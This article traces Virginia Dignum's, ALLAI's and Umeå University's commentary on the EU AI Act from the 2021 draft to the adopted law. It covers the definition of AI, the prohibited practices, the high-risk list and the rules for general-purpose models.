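# Virginia Dignum, Umeå University's AI Policy Lab and the EU AI Act

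## Dignum, the lab and the law they commented on

Virginia Dignum is a computer scientist and professor of responsible artificial intelligence at Umeå University in northern Sweden, where she directs the AI Policy Lab, a research centre on the governance of AI. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Dignum took part in the advisory work before the proposal and then commented on the drafts. Since the law was adopted, she and colleagues at the lab have responded to attempts to amend it.

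The lab opened in January 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the text of the AI Act. Any earlier comments on the law are therefore Dignum's own, or come from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI that she co-founded, or in one case from the university. She signed some texts with Catelijne Muller, the lawyer who leads ALLAI. Others appeared under ALLAI's name alone, so Dignum did not necessarily write them.

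### Dignum's posts and the lab

Dignum's first job, in 1986, was to develop an AI system for planning subsidised housing in Lisbon. It once proposed giving a family a house where other people already lived. In the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Leading the way for ethical AI*, she says this was when she understood how much such systems depend on reliable data. She earned a doctorate in AI at Utrecht in 2004 and later worked at Delft University of Technology.

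Dignum's formal role in EU policy began in June 2018, when the European Commission appointed her to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. According to TU Delft's *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group* (2018), the Commission chose 52 experts from universities, civil society and industry to advise it on AI policy and related ethical, legal and social questions. The group's mandate ended in July 2020, nine months before the draft law came out, so Dignum made any comments on the draft after her membership had ended.

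Dignum took on two more roles in October 2018. On the 11th, she launched ALLAI at a conference in Amsterdam with Muller and the robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe. Muller noted in *ALLAI officially launched at WorldSummit AI* that all three were Dutch members of the expert group. ALLAI's aims, listed in its *WORKING TOGETHER FOR RESPONSIBLE AI*, include policy advice that builds on the group's work. According to the profile *Catelijne Muller* on the OECD's AI site, Muller also wrote the AI Act opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other interest groups. Agreement between that opinion and ALLAI's papers is therefore weak evidence of independent support.

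Dignum's other role was her chair at Umeå. Umeå University's *New professor with focus on ethical and societal impact of AI* (2018) described her as one of the first professors recruited through WASP, a Swedish research programme with Wallenberg funding and a budget of more than 3.5 billion kronor. She argued at the time that AI "can no longer be seen as an engineering or computer science discipline", a view the university repeated in its later statement to the Commission.

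Her more recent posts are mostly with international bodies, which have no vote on EU law. In October 2023 the United Nations appointed her to its advisory body on AI, as the only member from Sweden, according to Umeå University's *Virgina Dignum new member of the United Nation's AI Body* (2023). TU Wien's *Virginia Dignum* also lists her roles in expert groups at UNESCO and the OECD, as chair of the technology policy council of the ACM (a computing society), and as co-chair of an ethics initiative at the IEEE (an engineering society).

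On 18 January 2024, six weeks after the political agreement on the Act, Umeå University (2024) announced the AI Policy Lab with Dignum as scientific director. The new premises opened that June. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation pays part of the costs. In Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum*, she describes herself as also being senior adviser to the Wallenberg Foundations.

The announcement named the AI Act as an example of the policies the lab would study. Researchers from different faculties would join the permanent staff on short fellowships, and the lab would offer workshops and training for policymakers and the public. Umeå University also promised "expert advice on regulations and compliance" to help put AI policy into effect. This focus on carrying out rules fits the date, because by then there was little left to negotiate. A year later, the AI Policy Lab's *Submission to the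 United Nations to identify the terms of reference* (2025) described the mission more broadly, as giving policymakers, industry leaders and the public expert insight into AI's implications. The lab's papers on the Act all date from this later period.

### The Ethics Guidelines and the White Paper

The expert group's best-known product is the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI of 8 April 2019. A first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. Compliance was voluntary, and the guidelines asked that AI be lawful, ethical and robust. Their core is a set of seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises and against which ALLAI and others later measured the draft law:

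1. Human agency and oversight: AI should help people make informed decisions, and people must be able to oversee it.
2. Technical robustness and safety: systems should be secure, accurate and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: developers should respect privacy, look after the quality of their data and control who has access to it.
4. Transparency: it should be possible to trace and explain a system's decisions, and people should know when they are dealing with a machine.
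5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers should avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible to people with disabilities and involve those whom a system affects.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: AI should benefit everyone, future generations included, and be sustainable.
7. Accountability: someone must answer for the outcomes, auditors must be able to examine the system, and people whom it harms need a way to obtain redress.

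Two months later the group published 33 policy recommendations, which were less noticed but went further than the guidelines. According to Smuha (2025), in the critical legal history *The European Union’s AI Act*, the group asked for new legal safeguards scaled to risk, with a precautionary approach where the risk was unacceptable. It recommended making the guidelines mandatory for public bodies. For companies, it asked the Commission to consider compulsory assessments, outside oversight before a system goes into use, and effective redress. Dignum's group had therefore called for legislation while the Commission's official instrument was still a voluntary code.

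It is hard to say how much the group's recommendations influenced the European Commission. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, soon to be the Commission's president, promised a law on AI, but Smuha thinks nobody will ever know whether the recommendations prompted her. The Commission calls the group's work "central" to its approach. But its White Paper of February 2020, a blueprint for legislation, adopted only part of the advice. It proposed new duties for high-risk AI, modelled on the seven requirements. It placed all other AI in a single category with no new duties, and included no precautionary treatment of unacceptable harm.

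Umeå University answered the public consultation on the White Paper. The Vice-Chancellor, Hans Adolfsson, signed the statement, so it is the university's position, although Dignum spoke for it in Hansson's (2020) news report, *Umeå University statement on European approach for AI*. The university agreed with the risk-based approach and the need for a regulatory framework, provided that fundamental rights were at the centre. It argued that AI's potential effects were too large to leave outside democratic oversight and that "without rules no one wins". It asked the Commission to involve the humanities and social sciences in the work, and Dignum called a broad multidisciplinary view of AI the key to making it sustainable and trusted.

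The university had its own interest in the matter. The same statement mentioned more than 70 new AI researchers and an investment of some 500 million kronor over ten years in research meant to centre on human values. According to Hansson, the statement did not object to the two-way split between high-risk and other AI or to the absence of bans. It was a friendly letter about general direction, written when there was no legal text to examine.

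### How the Act works

The adopted law covers a wide range of software. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The law's requirements depend on what people use the system for. The European Commission distinguishes four levels of risk.

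| Level of risk | Everyday example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring: rating people on their behaviour and treating them worse for it in an unrelated matter | The use is illegal |
| High | Software that sorts job applicants' CVs | The system may enter the market only if it meets set requirements |
| Transparency, or "limited" | A customer-service chatbot | People must learn that they are talking to a machine |
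| Minimal | A spam filter | No new duties |

Most of the law's text concerns the second row, high-risk systems, though most AI in use in the EU falls in the bottom row. A system can count as high-risk either because it is part of a product that already needs a safety check under EU law, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device, or because it serves a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Dignum's 1986 housing planner would probably count today, since the annex includes systems that authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits. But Smuha points out that a provider may escape the requirements if it concludes from its own assessment that a listed system poses no significant risk.

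The main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The provider of the CV-sorting software, for example, has to identify and reduce the risks to applicants, check that the training data are suitable and look for bias in them, write technical documentation, and build the software so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it. The software must also be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Before selling it, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the software meets these requirements. Depending on the system, either the provider or an outside body does the assessment. The provider must keep monitoring the software after the sale.

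The employer who buys the software is the deployer and has fewer duties than the provider. It must follow the instructions, keep a human in charge and monitor how the system performs. Providers and deployers must both report serious incidents. Public bodies, and companies that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. The rejected applicant can complain to an authority and, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, has a right to an explanation of a decision based on the system.

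This way of dividing the work comes from EU product law, which has long required manufacturers to check toys and radio equipment before sale. Smuha objects that an AI system in a welfare office is more like part of an institution than like a toy, and that its maker may judge which risks are "acceptable" very differently from the people who bear them. The high-risk requirements still clearly resemble the Ethics Guidelines. Oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency each have their own article. Fairness appears mainly as a duty to look for bias in data, and societal and environmental well-being has no article among these requirements.

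General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fit badly into a scheme that sorts systems by use, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. The Act therefore has separate rules for them, which is why Smuha counts five tiers instead of the Commission's four. Every provider of such a model must document it, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work.

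Much of this wording is open to interpretation. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves technical standards to define that for each kind of system. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU has officially published a harmonised standard's reference, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the law. National authorities watch the market, while the AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models and can demand documents, order corrections and impose fines. A board of member states, a scientific panel and a forum of interested parties advise them. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, fines are a share of a company's worldwide turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is higher, with lighter treatment for small firms.

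### From draft to law

The AI Act's text changed a good deal between 2021 and 2024, so comments on it make sense only when read with the version they addressed. For example, ALLAI's proposals on the definition of AI, the bans and the high-risk list respond to the Commission's original draft.

- 21 April 2021: the Commission presents that draft. It goes beyond the White Paper by adding a class of prohibited uses.
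- 6 December 2022: the Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers sit, adopts its position. It narrows the definition of AI, as Pingen (2023), in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, reported, and adds modest provisions on general-purpose AI.
- 14 June 2023: the European Parliament adopts its negotiating position. The vote, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recorded, is 499 to 28 with 93 abstentions. Parliament wants a broader definition, more duties for general-purpose models and remedies for people whom AI affects.
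- 9 December 2023: after three days of talks, negotiators for the Council and Parliament reach a political agreement.
- March 2024: Parliament approves the agreed text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.
- 21 May 2024: the Council formally adopts it.
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.

The Act's duties take effect in stages. The first bans applied from February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models from that August. The high-risk requirements were due later, and the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 and that became law in July 2026, delayed them further. The Commission now says they will apply to Annex III uses, such as CV-sorting software, from 2 December 2027, about a year from now, and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material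 or intimate images of people without their consent.

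## 2021 and 2022: the definition of AI, the bans and the high-risk list

Dignum commented through ALLAI on 21 April 2021, the day the Commission released its draft AI Act. Umeå University sent the Swedish government its formal reply, *Yttrande över Europeiska kommissionens förslag till förordning om harmoniserade regler* (2021), on 7 June. In it, Ruth Mannelqvist, dean of the social science faculty, told the Ministry of Infrastructure that the university had no comments. Her faculty had prepared the reply for the whole university. She gave no reason and did not mention Dignum or the previous year's statement, in which the vice-chancellor had argued for regulation. The university therefore took no position on the objections that Dignum and ALLAI were raising.

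Uppsala University withheld its support in the same consultation. It adopted an opinion by two legal scholars as its reply, *Europeiska kommissionens förslag till förordning om harmoniserade regler för artificiell intelligens* (Lind and Friberg, 2021). They pointed out that existing law already covered AI to some extent, and suggested reforming it instead of adding another layer of rules. They also doubted that the EU's power to regulate the internal market extended to automated decisions within a member state's own administration.

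ALLAI started from the same premise but concluded that the new rules should come on top of the old ones. AI "never operated in a lawless world", Muller said in ALLAI's press release *EU’s AI Regulation* (2021). ALLAI welcomed the proposal as a milestone and noted that it included most of ALLAI's earlier recommendations in some form. It objected to the wording, starting with the definition of AI.

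### What counts as AI

The draft's Article 3(1) set two conditions. An AI system had to be software that pursues goals set by people and produces outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that influence its surroundings. Its developers also had to have used at least one technique from Annex I, which, as Legal AIR's *AI according to the European Commission* explains, had three parts:

- machine learning, including deep learning;
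- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems, which apply rules taken from specialists;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising a probability as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods.

Dignum objected to the list. In the press release, she said that AI comes in many "flavours" and that some are "fully transparent, deterministic and explainable, but still invasive". She wanted the law to be based on "properties or possible results or impacts" instead. A law based on impacts can cover a program because of what it does to people, regardless of how it works, but a law based on properties has to name the features that make software AI, and some harmful programs will lack whichever features it names. In *Draft AI Act*, published that August, Muller and Dignum asked for a definition based on the characteristics or properties "that are relevant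 to be regulated".

Lind and Friberg had a more practical worry, that a company could avoid the rules by building its product with a technique that was not on the list. They asked whether the Commission had considered regulating functionality, since such rules might last longer as the technology changed.

Industry wanted a narrower definition. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association that had also taken part in the High-Level Expert Group's work, called the draft's definition "too wide". It argued that statistical and search methods were basic techniques, and that companies would have to check ordinary software against the law even when it raised no concern. It suggested covering only techniques that might pose a high risk, for instance because they keep evolving. The think tank CEPS defended a broad definition as key to the Act's success and proposed that the AI Office tailor the rules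 to particular sectors.

ALLAI returned to the subject in 2022 with *AIA in-depth*, a series of papers on the draft AI Act (AIA). The overview names no author, though Muller described the papers as work done with her team. The first paper criticised both the Commission's definition and a compromise from the Slovenian presidency of the Council for focusing on techniques. It proposed an alternative intended to provide legal certainty while leaving room for interpretation.

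The European Economic and Social Committee's *KI-Verordnung* (2021), the opinion that Muller drafted, contains a full replacement text for the definition of AI. The committee recommended deleting Annex I because AI scientists disputed some of its examples and found other techniques missing. The remaining definition covered software that automatically generates content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, and so influences its surroundings. Neither ALLAI nor Dignum signed this wording.

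The committee's definition has no list of techniques for developers to design around. But it also worsens DIGITALEUROPE's problem, since a payroll program easily fits it. The defence of this definition is that being classed as AI adds few duties under this law, because most depend on how the system is used. A company would still have to establish that its use was not on the high-risk list.

By September 2022 Muller was content with the direction of the talks. In *AIA*, their written answers for a Bundestag hearing, Muller and Schöppl (2022) called the Czech presidency's latest definition "an important improvement" because it dropped Annex I and focused on properties. The Council's position that December still named machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches in the definition itself. The adopted Article 3(1) names no technique and makes inference the test.

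### A fraud score written by hand

In a hypothetical welfare office, inspectors write twenty rules for deciding which claimants to investigate. For example, a claimant gets two points for having moved house in the past year, three for sharing a bank account with another claimant, and five for an income that does not match the tax records. A program adds up the points, and an inspector visits anyone with eight or more. The program does not learn from data, and anyone who has the rules can check the total.

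Under the draft, this was probably AI, because Annex I included expert systems and computer scientists have long regarded hand-written rules as a branch of the field. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) gives the example of MYCIN, a 1972 program that made diagnoses from blood tests using rules drawn from doctors' knowledge. It is debatable whether a sum of twenty rules amounts to an expert system, and DIGITALEUROPE complained about this kind of uncertainty.

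It was less clear that the program would have counted as high-risk. The draft's Annex III covered systems that authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, but it did not mention fraud scores. In *AIA in-depth #3a*, ALLAI asked for them to be added.

Under an approach based on effects, such as Dignum's, the law should cover the score whatever technique produces it, because the score exposes people to investigation. The Committee's wording would lead to the same result. ALLAI was less consistent about how the law should then treat this use. In its paper, it proposed adding fraud prediction in public services to the high-risk list. Eleven days after ALLAI put the full series online, Muller and Schöppl listed the same use among those to prohibit.

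The program most likely falls outside the adopted law's definition of AI. Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, excludes systems that automatically execute rules defined only by people. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which Backer (2025) reproduces, also exclude basic data processing that follows fixed instructions. However, they include systems that reason from encoded expert knowledge, such as early medical expert systems.

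So the result depends on how the office builds its tool. If it puts the same rules into a knowledge base with an engine that draws conclusions from them, the Act may apply. If it lets software learn the points from old fraud cases, the Act almost certainly applies. Deloitte's *Defining AI under the EU AI Act* explains that adaptiveness is optional, so this holds even if the software stops learning once it is in use. The learned version would probably also be high-risk, because *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that a system for a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. The inspector's final say would not change that, since human involvement has no effect on the classification in the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high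 risk AI systems*.

A claimant could get the same visit from the same inspector in every version. Dignum got a definition based on a property, but that property is inference, which excludes many of the transparent, deterministic programs she had used to make her case. Data protection and administrative law still apply to those programs.

### The bans

Muller and Dignum praised the Commission for daring to ban some AI practices, but argued that each ban was too narrow. The ban on manipulation covered subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's age or disability, and only where physical or psychological harm was likely. They thought it would catch rare cases and miss "harmful conditioning and manipulation", which they considered one of AI's most worrying and widespread capabilities.

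The European Economic and Social Committee explained the gap more fully. It said that AI often only selects who sees the hidden message, and that the damage may be to an election rather than to anyone's health. Its proposed replacement dropped the subliminal element and covered any system intended to change behaviour in a way that could harm fundamental rights, health, safety, democracy or the rule of law. This very wide ban would have required a court to decide when political persuasion harms democracy.

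The adopted article adds deliberately manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban, and protects people in a vulnerable social or economic situation. The ban requires significant harm to people, so damage to democracy alone is not enough. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* gives the example of a toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges.

Muller and Dignum proposed that a social score is unacceptable when the information behind it is not reasonably relevant, related or proportionate to the assessment. Under this test, the welfare office could count undeclared income but not overdue library books. However, software finds many correlations, and the test doesn't specify whether a correlation is enough to make information relevant. If people with overdue books turned out to commit more benefit fraud, the office could argue that the books were relevant.

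ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2* (April 2022) also asked for the social scoring ban to cover private actors, because the draft applied it only to public authorities. The final law covers both, and bans scoring that leads to detrimental treatment if that treatment is out of proportion to the behaviour or occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports one of the Commission's examples of banned scoring, an insurer that uses people's spending and financial information to decide who may have life insurance. Under the guidelines, lawful credit scoring falls outside the ban.

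The draft and ALLAI differed most on biometrics. The Commission proposed to ban the police, with some exceptions, from identifying people at a distance in real time, for instance with facial recognition in a public square. Muller pointed out on the first day that much biometric technology is used to judge mood or character from a face, a walk or a heart rate, rather than to identify anyone. She considered such systems highly intrusive and "scientifically questionable", but the draft generally required only that people be told about them.

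Muller and Dignum called for a ban on all of it, by companies as well as authorities. They described this as broadly in line with the EU's data protection bodies, which, according to Verfassungsblog (2021), had asked for a ban in publicly accessible spaces. Muller and Schöppl later allowed that healthcare might need exceptions. Lind and Friberg found a problem with the draft's exception for police searches for potential victims of crime, because the police may not know beforehand whether the person they are looking for is a victim, an offender or neither.

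The final law prohibits some uses of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, as well as the untargeted scraping of facial images, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban on emotion recognition applies only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and the ban on biometric categorisation covers only sensitive traits such as race or sexual orientation. The ban on real-time identification by the police still has exceptions, and the law does not prohibit identification by others or after the event as such.

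### The high-risk category

Muller and Dignum's most basic objection was to the high-risk category itself. They argued that it can "normalise and mainstream" uses that people still heavily criticise, often for bringing society too little benefit. The Commission assumed that a listed use was worth having and that requirements would make it safe enough. Once a provider has met the requirements, it can sell the system throughout the EU with a mark of conformity, and no one asks any longer whether such a system should be used at all.

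A good reply to this is that most of these uses already existed, and leaving them off the list would have freed them from the new duties without stopping them. Listing a use also does not make it lawful if other law forbids it, as the recitals of both the draft and the final Act state. The objection is more convincing for lie detectors that read faces, because good documentation and a human supervisor do not help the person under suspicion if the underlying science is wrong. ALLAI's 2022 papers therefore proposed moving biometric lie detection, predictive policing, judicial decisions and certain decisions on hiring and dismissal from the high-risk list to the bans. They also proposed banning AI for counting votes, whereas a year earlier Muller and Dignum had asked only for election uses to be classed as high-risk.

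ALLAI also objected that the Commission could add new uses to the list only within areas already on it, and that a system's class depended on the purpose its provider intended rather than on its reasonably foreseeable use. Lind and Friberg thought the draft left unclear how serious a risk had to be. They compared it with the law on financing terrorism, which punishes collecting money long before any attack. They argued that legislators may regulate conduct that far removed from the harm, but that companies must be able to tell what the law covers.

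On the first day, Dignum responded to the draft's treatment of discrimination, which focused mainly on the quality of data. She argued that designing anything means making choices, which are biased by nature. For example, if a firm's designers define a good employee as someone who has never taken long leave, the software will mark down many parents even if every record is correct. Dignum wanted "socio-technical processes" that consider the people and organisation around a system as well as its dataset. In *AIA in-depth #3b*, ALLAI turned this into more specific requests, such as involving the people concerned in managing risks and requiring developers to justify the features a model uses.

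DIGITALEUROPE objected to the same data rule for a different reason, saying that datasets "free of errors and complete" were almost impossible to achieve. The final text requires this only "to the best extent possible" and adds a duty to examine data for possible biases and reduce them. This addresses the industry's objection better than Dignum's. One of ALLAI's requests was also partly at odds with her aim. ALLAI wanted to delete Article 10(5), which lets providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. Deleting it would protect privacy, but a developer who does not know which group people belong to has trouble finding out whether a system treats the groups differently.

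Muller and Dignum counted five elements of the Ethics Guidelines that were missing from the high-risk requirements: human agency; privacy; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; explainability; and environmental and social well-being. Muller and Schöppl argued against relying on other laws to protect privacy and equality, because data protection law covers only personal data and its right to human intervention applies only to fully automated decisions. Putting the missing elements in the Act would also bind private companies more directly to human rights. DIGITALEUROPE doubted that product rules could achieve this, since risks to rights depend on the particular use and a provider often cannot assess them. The legislators later gave deployers part of the job of assessing these risks, through the fundamental rights impact assessment.

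Finally, Muller and Dignum wanted some decisions to remain "the prerogative of humans", especially morally weighty ones in areas such as the courts, policing, social services, healthcare and education. This goes further than human oversight, which lets a system decide under a person's supervision. Muller and Schöppl gave two reasons: most AI could not make such decisions at a human level, and it was questionable whether anyone should want it to. The first reason is weaker now than it was in 2022, but the second does not depend on how capable the software is. Reserving a decision for humans can still be an empty formality if an official approves whatever the software recommends, and Muller and Schöppl noted the many court cases over what counts as "meaningful human intervention" under data protection law.

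### The requests and the adopted law

The table compares the main requests with the Act as adopted in 2024. A match does not show that Dignum or ALLAI influenced the Act. Data protection authorities and many members of Parliament also wanted wider biometric bans, for example, and negotiators had their own reasons for each compromise.

| Request | Made by | Adopted law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
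| Define AI by its properties, not by techniques | Muller and Dignum | Article 3(1) has no list and requires inference; most fixed, hand-written rules fall outside | Partly met |
| Cover AI already in use ("legacy AI") | Muller and Dignum | Article 111 generally exempts older high-risk systems until their design changes significantly, but sets a deadline for those meant for public authorities | Partly met |
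| Widen the ban on manipulation | Muller and Dignum | Article 5(1)(a) and (b) add deceptive techniques and more vulnerable groups, but require significant harm | Partly met |
| Apply the social-scoring ban to private actors | ALLAI | Article 5(1)(c) covers them | Met |
| Ban scores based on irrelevant or disproportionate information | Muller and Dignum | Article 5(1)(c) tests the resulting treatment instead | Partly met |
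| Ban biometric recognition by public and private bodies | Muller and Dignum | Article 5(1)(e) to (h) ban certain uses | Partly met |
| Ban predictive policing | ALLAI | Article 5(1)(d) bans predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits | Partly met |
| Ban AI for judicial decisions and certain decisions on hiring and dismissal | ALLAI | Annex III treats AI in these areas as high-risk | Not met |
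| Classify systems by reasonably foreseeable use as well | ALLAI | Article 6 and Annex III go by intended purpose | Not met |
| Add fraud prediction in public services to the high-risk list | ALLAI | Annex III covers decisions to reduce or reclaim benefits, as the draft did, without naming fraud | Not met |
| Add elections and content moderation to the high-risk list | Muller and Dignum | Annex III includes systems meant to influence votes, but not content moderation | Partly met |
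| Require a fundamental rights assessment for all high-risk AI | ALLAI | Article 27 requires it of public bodies and some private deployers | Partly met |
| Add the missing elements of the Ethics Guidelines | Muller and Dignum | Article 10 requires checks for bias and Article 86 gives a right to an explanation; Article 95 leaves environmental goals to voluntary codes | Partly met |
| Reserve certain decisions for humans | Muller and Dignum | Article 14 requires human oversight; only a recital says that judges must make the final decision | Not met |

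## 2023: general-purpose AI and the Parliament's text

The Commission's 2021 draft classified AI systems by the purpose their provider intended, which left a gap for general-purpose AI. The developer of a large language model could call it a general text tool and stay out of the high-risk category, even if customers used it to rank job applicants.

### The Council's answer and Parliament's

The member states' representatives agreed on the Council's position on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. The text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), covered systems that a provider intends for generally applicable functions such as translation or answering questions. Under Article 4b, such a system had to meet the high-risk requirements if it "may be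 used" for a high-risk purpose, alone or as a component, so the requirements depended on its possible uses rather than its intended purpose.

Two provisions weakened the rule. The requirements would apply only after the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose AI in secondary legislation, which it had up to 18 months to do. Article 4c also exempted any provider that explicitly and in good faith excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system. A developer who wrote "not for recruitment" in the manual but knew that some customers were recruiters should have lost the exemption, but an authority would have had to show what the developer knew.

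By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 as the first version of the law to take full account of this development. Parliament regulated foundation models, which are models trained on broad data that others adapt to many tasks. Its Article 28b imposed duties on the developer before anyone had chosen a use:

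- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remain;
- check the data for suitability and bias;
- test the model, with independent experts involved, for qualities such as predictability, interpretability and security;
- reduce energy use and make it measurable;
- write documentation and instructions for the firms that build on the model;
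- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative AI also had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. These duties applied to open-source models too.

### Dignum's article of 15 June 2023

Dignum responded the day after the vote with *Future-proofing AI*, an article in The Progressive Post. She called a European legal framework for AI an important task, but most of the article is about what regulation should achieve. She did not discuss Article 28b or the Council's alternative.

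Dignum's main point about general-purpose AI was that its risk depends on how it is used. She wrote that a generative model poses very different dangers when it summarises a newspaper article than when it gives medical advice. A single risk label therefore fits such a model badly. Dignum did not say whether the model's developer or the company offering medical advice should prevent harm from that advice.

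She also returned to the definition of AI. A person wronged by an automated decision, she argued, does not care whether "a sophisticated AI algorithm or a simple spreadsheet" made it, because the decision needs correcting either way. She concluded that too narrow an understanding of AI would not improve public trust. But even a broad definition of AI would leave out many spreadsheets, so her example better supports rights against automated decisions in general. Dignum partly acknowledged this by pointing to the many laws, directives and standards that already apply to AI. She wrote that helping people understand and combine them matters as much as adding new rules.

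Dignum listed four ethical problems: decisions that people cannot understand, bias, the treatment of people as no more than their data, and concentrated power. The last is the most relevant to large models. She warned that a few organisations, most of them private, are increasingly the ones able to deploy large AI systems and benefit from them, and that this weakens democratic accountability and deepens social and economic divides.

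This concern also shaped her reply to people who feared that AI might threaten humanity's existence. AI is not out of control, she wrote, but "we are losing control on those that develop and exploit AI". She was describing the present danger, and gave no argument that AI could not escape control later. The two worries are compatible, and some of her remedies would help with both.

Dignum wanted concrete requirements, "not just nice words" about principles, which is notable from a member of the group that wrote the Ethics Guidelines. She said a system should meet technical requirements on transparency and explainability before it became available, and that there should be audits of the organisations that deploy it and "maybe also" demands on the expertise of its users. She compared this with testing medicines before release and requiring a licence to drive. The licence comparison is easier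 to apply, because regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions, on evidence about those conditions, and a language model has no comparable list of uses.

Dignum also drew on the experience of gene technology to argue that regulators should keep monitoring generative AI. A 2021 Commission study had found that when legislation struggles to keep pace with science, it can cause legal uncertainty and make rules hard to implement. She noted that gene technology has an international agreement, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, while global coordination on AI was less established, despite work at UNESCO, the OECD and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence.

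She rejected the idea of an AI "arms race" because it assumes a single finish line and only one direction to run. In her view, such thinking undermines the slow research needed to explore AI's consequences and improve the rules. She argued that regulation should encourage this research and be a "powerful steppingstone for innovation", signalling what society expects of new products. Her examples were green energy, fair trade and LED lamps, but she described these as innovations that led to higher standards, when she needed examples of rules that led to innovation.

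### Muller's brief for ALLAI

Dignum left open who should meet the requirements, but ALLAI had already given an answer. In *General Purpose AI*, a brief dated 31 March, Muller (2023) argued that the provider of a general-purpose system should meet the high-risk requirements if a high-risk use of the system is reasonably foreseeable. Muller alone signed the brief, so its proposals are not Dignum's.

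Muller's first reason was that the market was moving towards a few very large models, so a fault in one could spread to many products. Her second was that if the same few models informed more and more decisions, the same people might face the same bias everywhere. She also thought the Council's definition was too vague to support a separate, lighter regime, since almost all AI does some kind of pattern detection.

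Providers objected that they could not know what customers would do. Muller replied that product safety law commonly expects manufacturers to consider foreseeable uses, and that her test covered only those. Another objection was that customers often have to retrain a model for a new field, such as detecting tumours. She answered that the draft already required providers to identify gaps in their data, so a developer could deliver a sound core model and warn a hospital about those gaps.

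In an annex, she went through the requirements one by one to see who could meet them. Suppose a small firm builds CV-sorting software on another company's language model:

- **Logging.** Muller said the firm could not make the system record events if the developer had left out that ability. That is too strong for inputs and outputs, since the firm can store every CV it sends and every score it receives. It is more convincing for what happens inside the model.
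- **Documentation.** The firm cannot describe training and testing that it did not do. Muller considered this duty reasonable and even desirable for the developer. Without technical help in interpreting outputs, she added, the model would remain a black box to the firm.
- **Human oversight.** Muller thought that technical measures for this could most likely be built only into the core model. She left to others the measures that depend on the user, and the rule that two people must confirm certain results.

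If the law exempted the developer, the small firm would have to meet every requirement itself, which Muller thought might be too expensive or even technically impossible. If the developer helped voluntarily, the firm would be wholly dependent on it. She expected fewer small firms to use such models and developers to gain more power. She also predicted that Parliament would act against contracts in which developers exclude their liability. Parliament's text did include an article making unfair terms imposed on small firms and start-ups non-binding.

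Muller conceded that under her proposal general-purpose systems might "always have to comply" with the high-risk requirements, even when people used them for harmless tasks. This is a serious drawback. Her test would exempt hardly any capable language models, because people can foreseeably use almost all of them for high-risk tasks such as ranking job applicants. She argued that compliance would raise the quality of all general-purpose systems. But she had assessed only who was best placed to meet each requirement, and had expressly not assessed whether anyone could. If no one could make a large model transparent enough, her rule would keep it off the EU market for every purpose.

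Muller and Dignum agreed that developers need binding duties, that a few companies were gaining too much power, and that good rules can help innovation. But Muller focused on what a developer can foresee and build in, while Dignum stressed how much the risk varies between uses and proposed audits of the organisations that deploy AI. Her contrast between news and medicine could easily be used to argue against Muller's rule.

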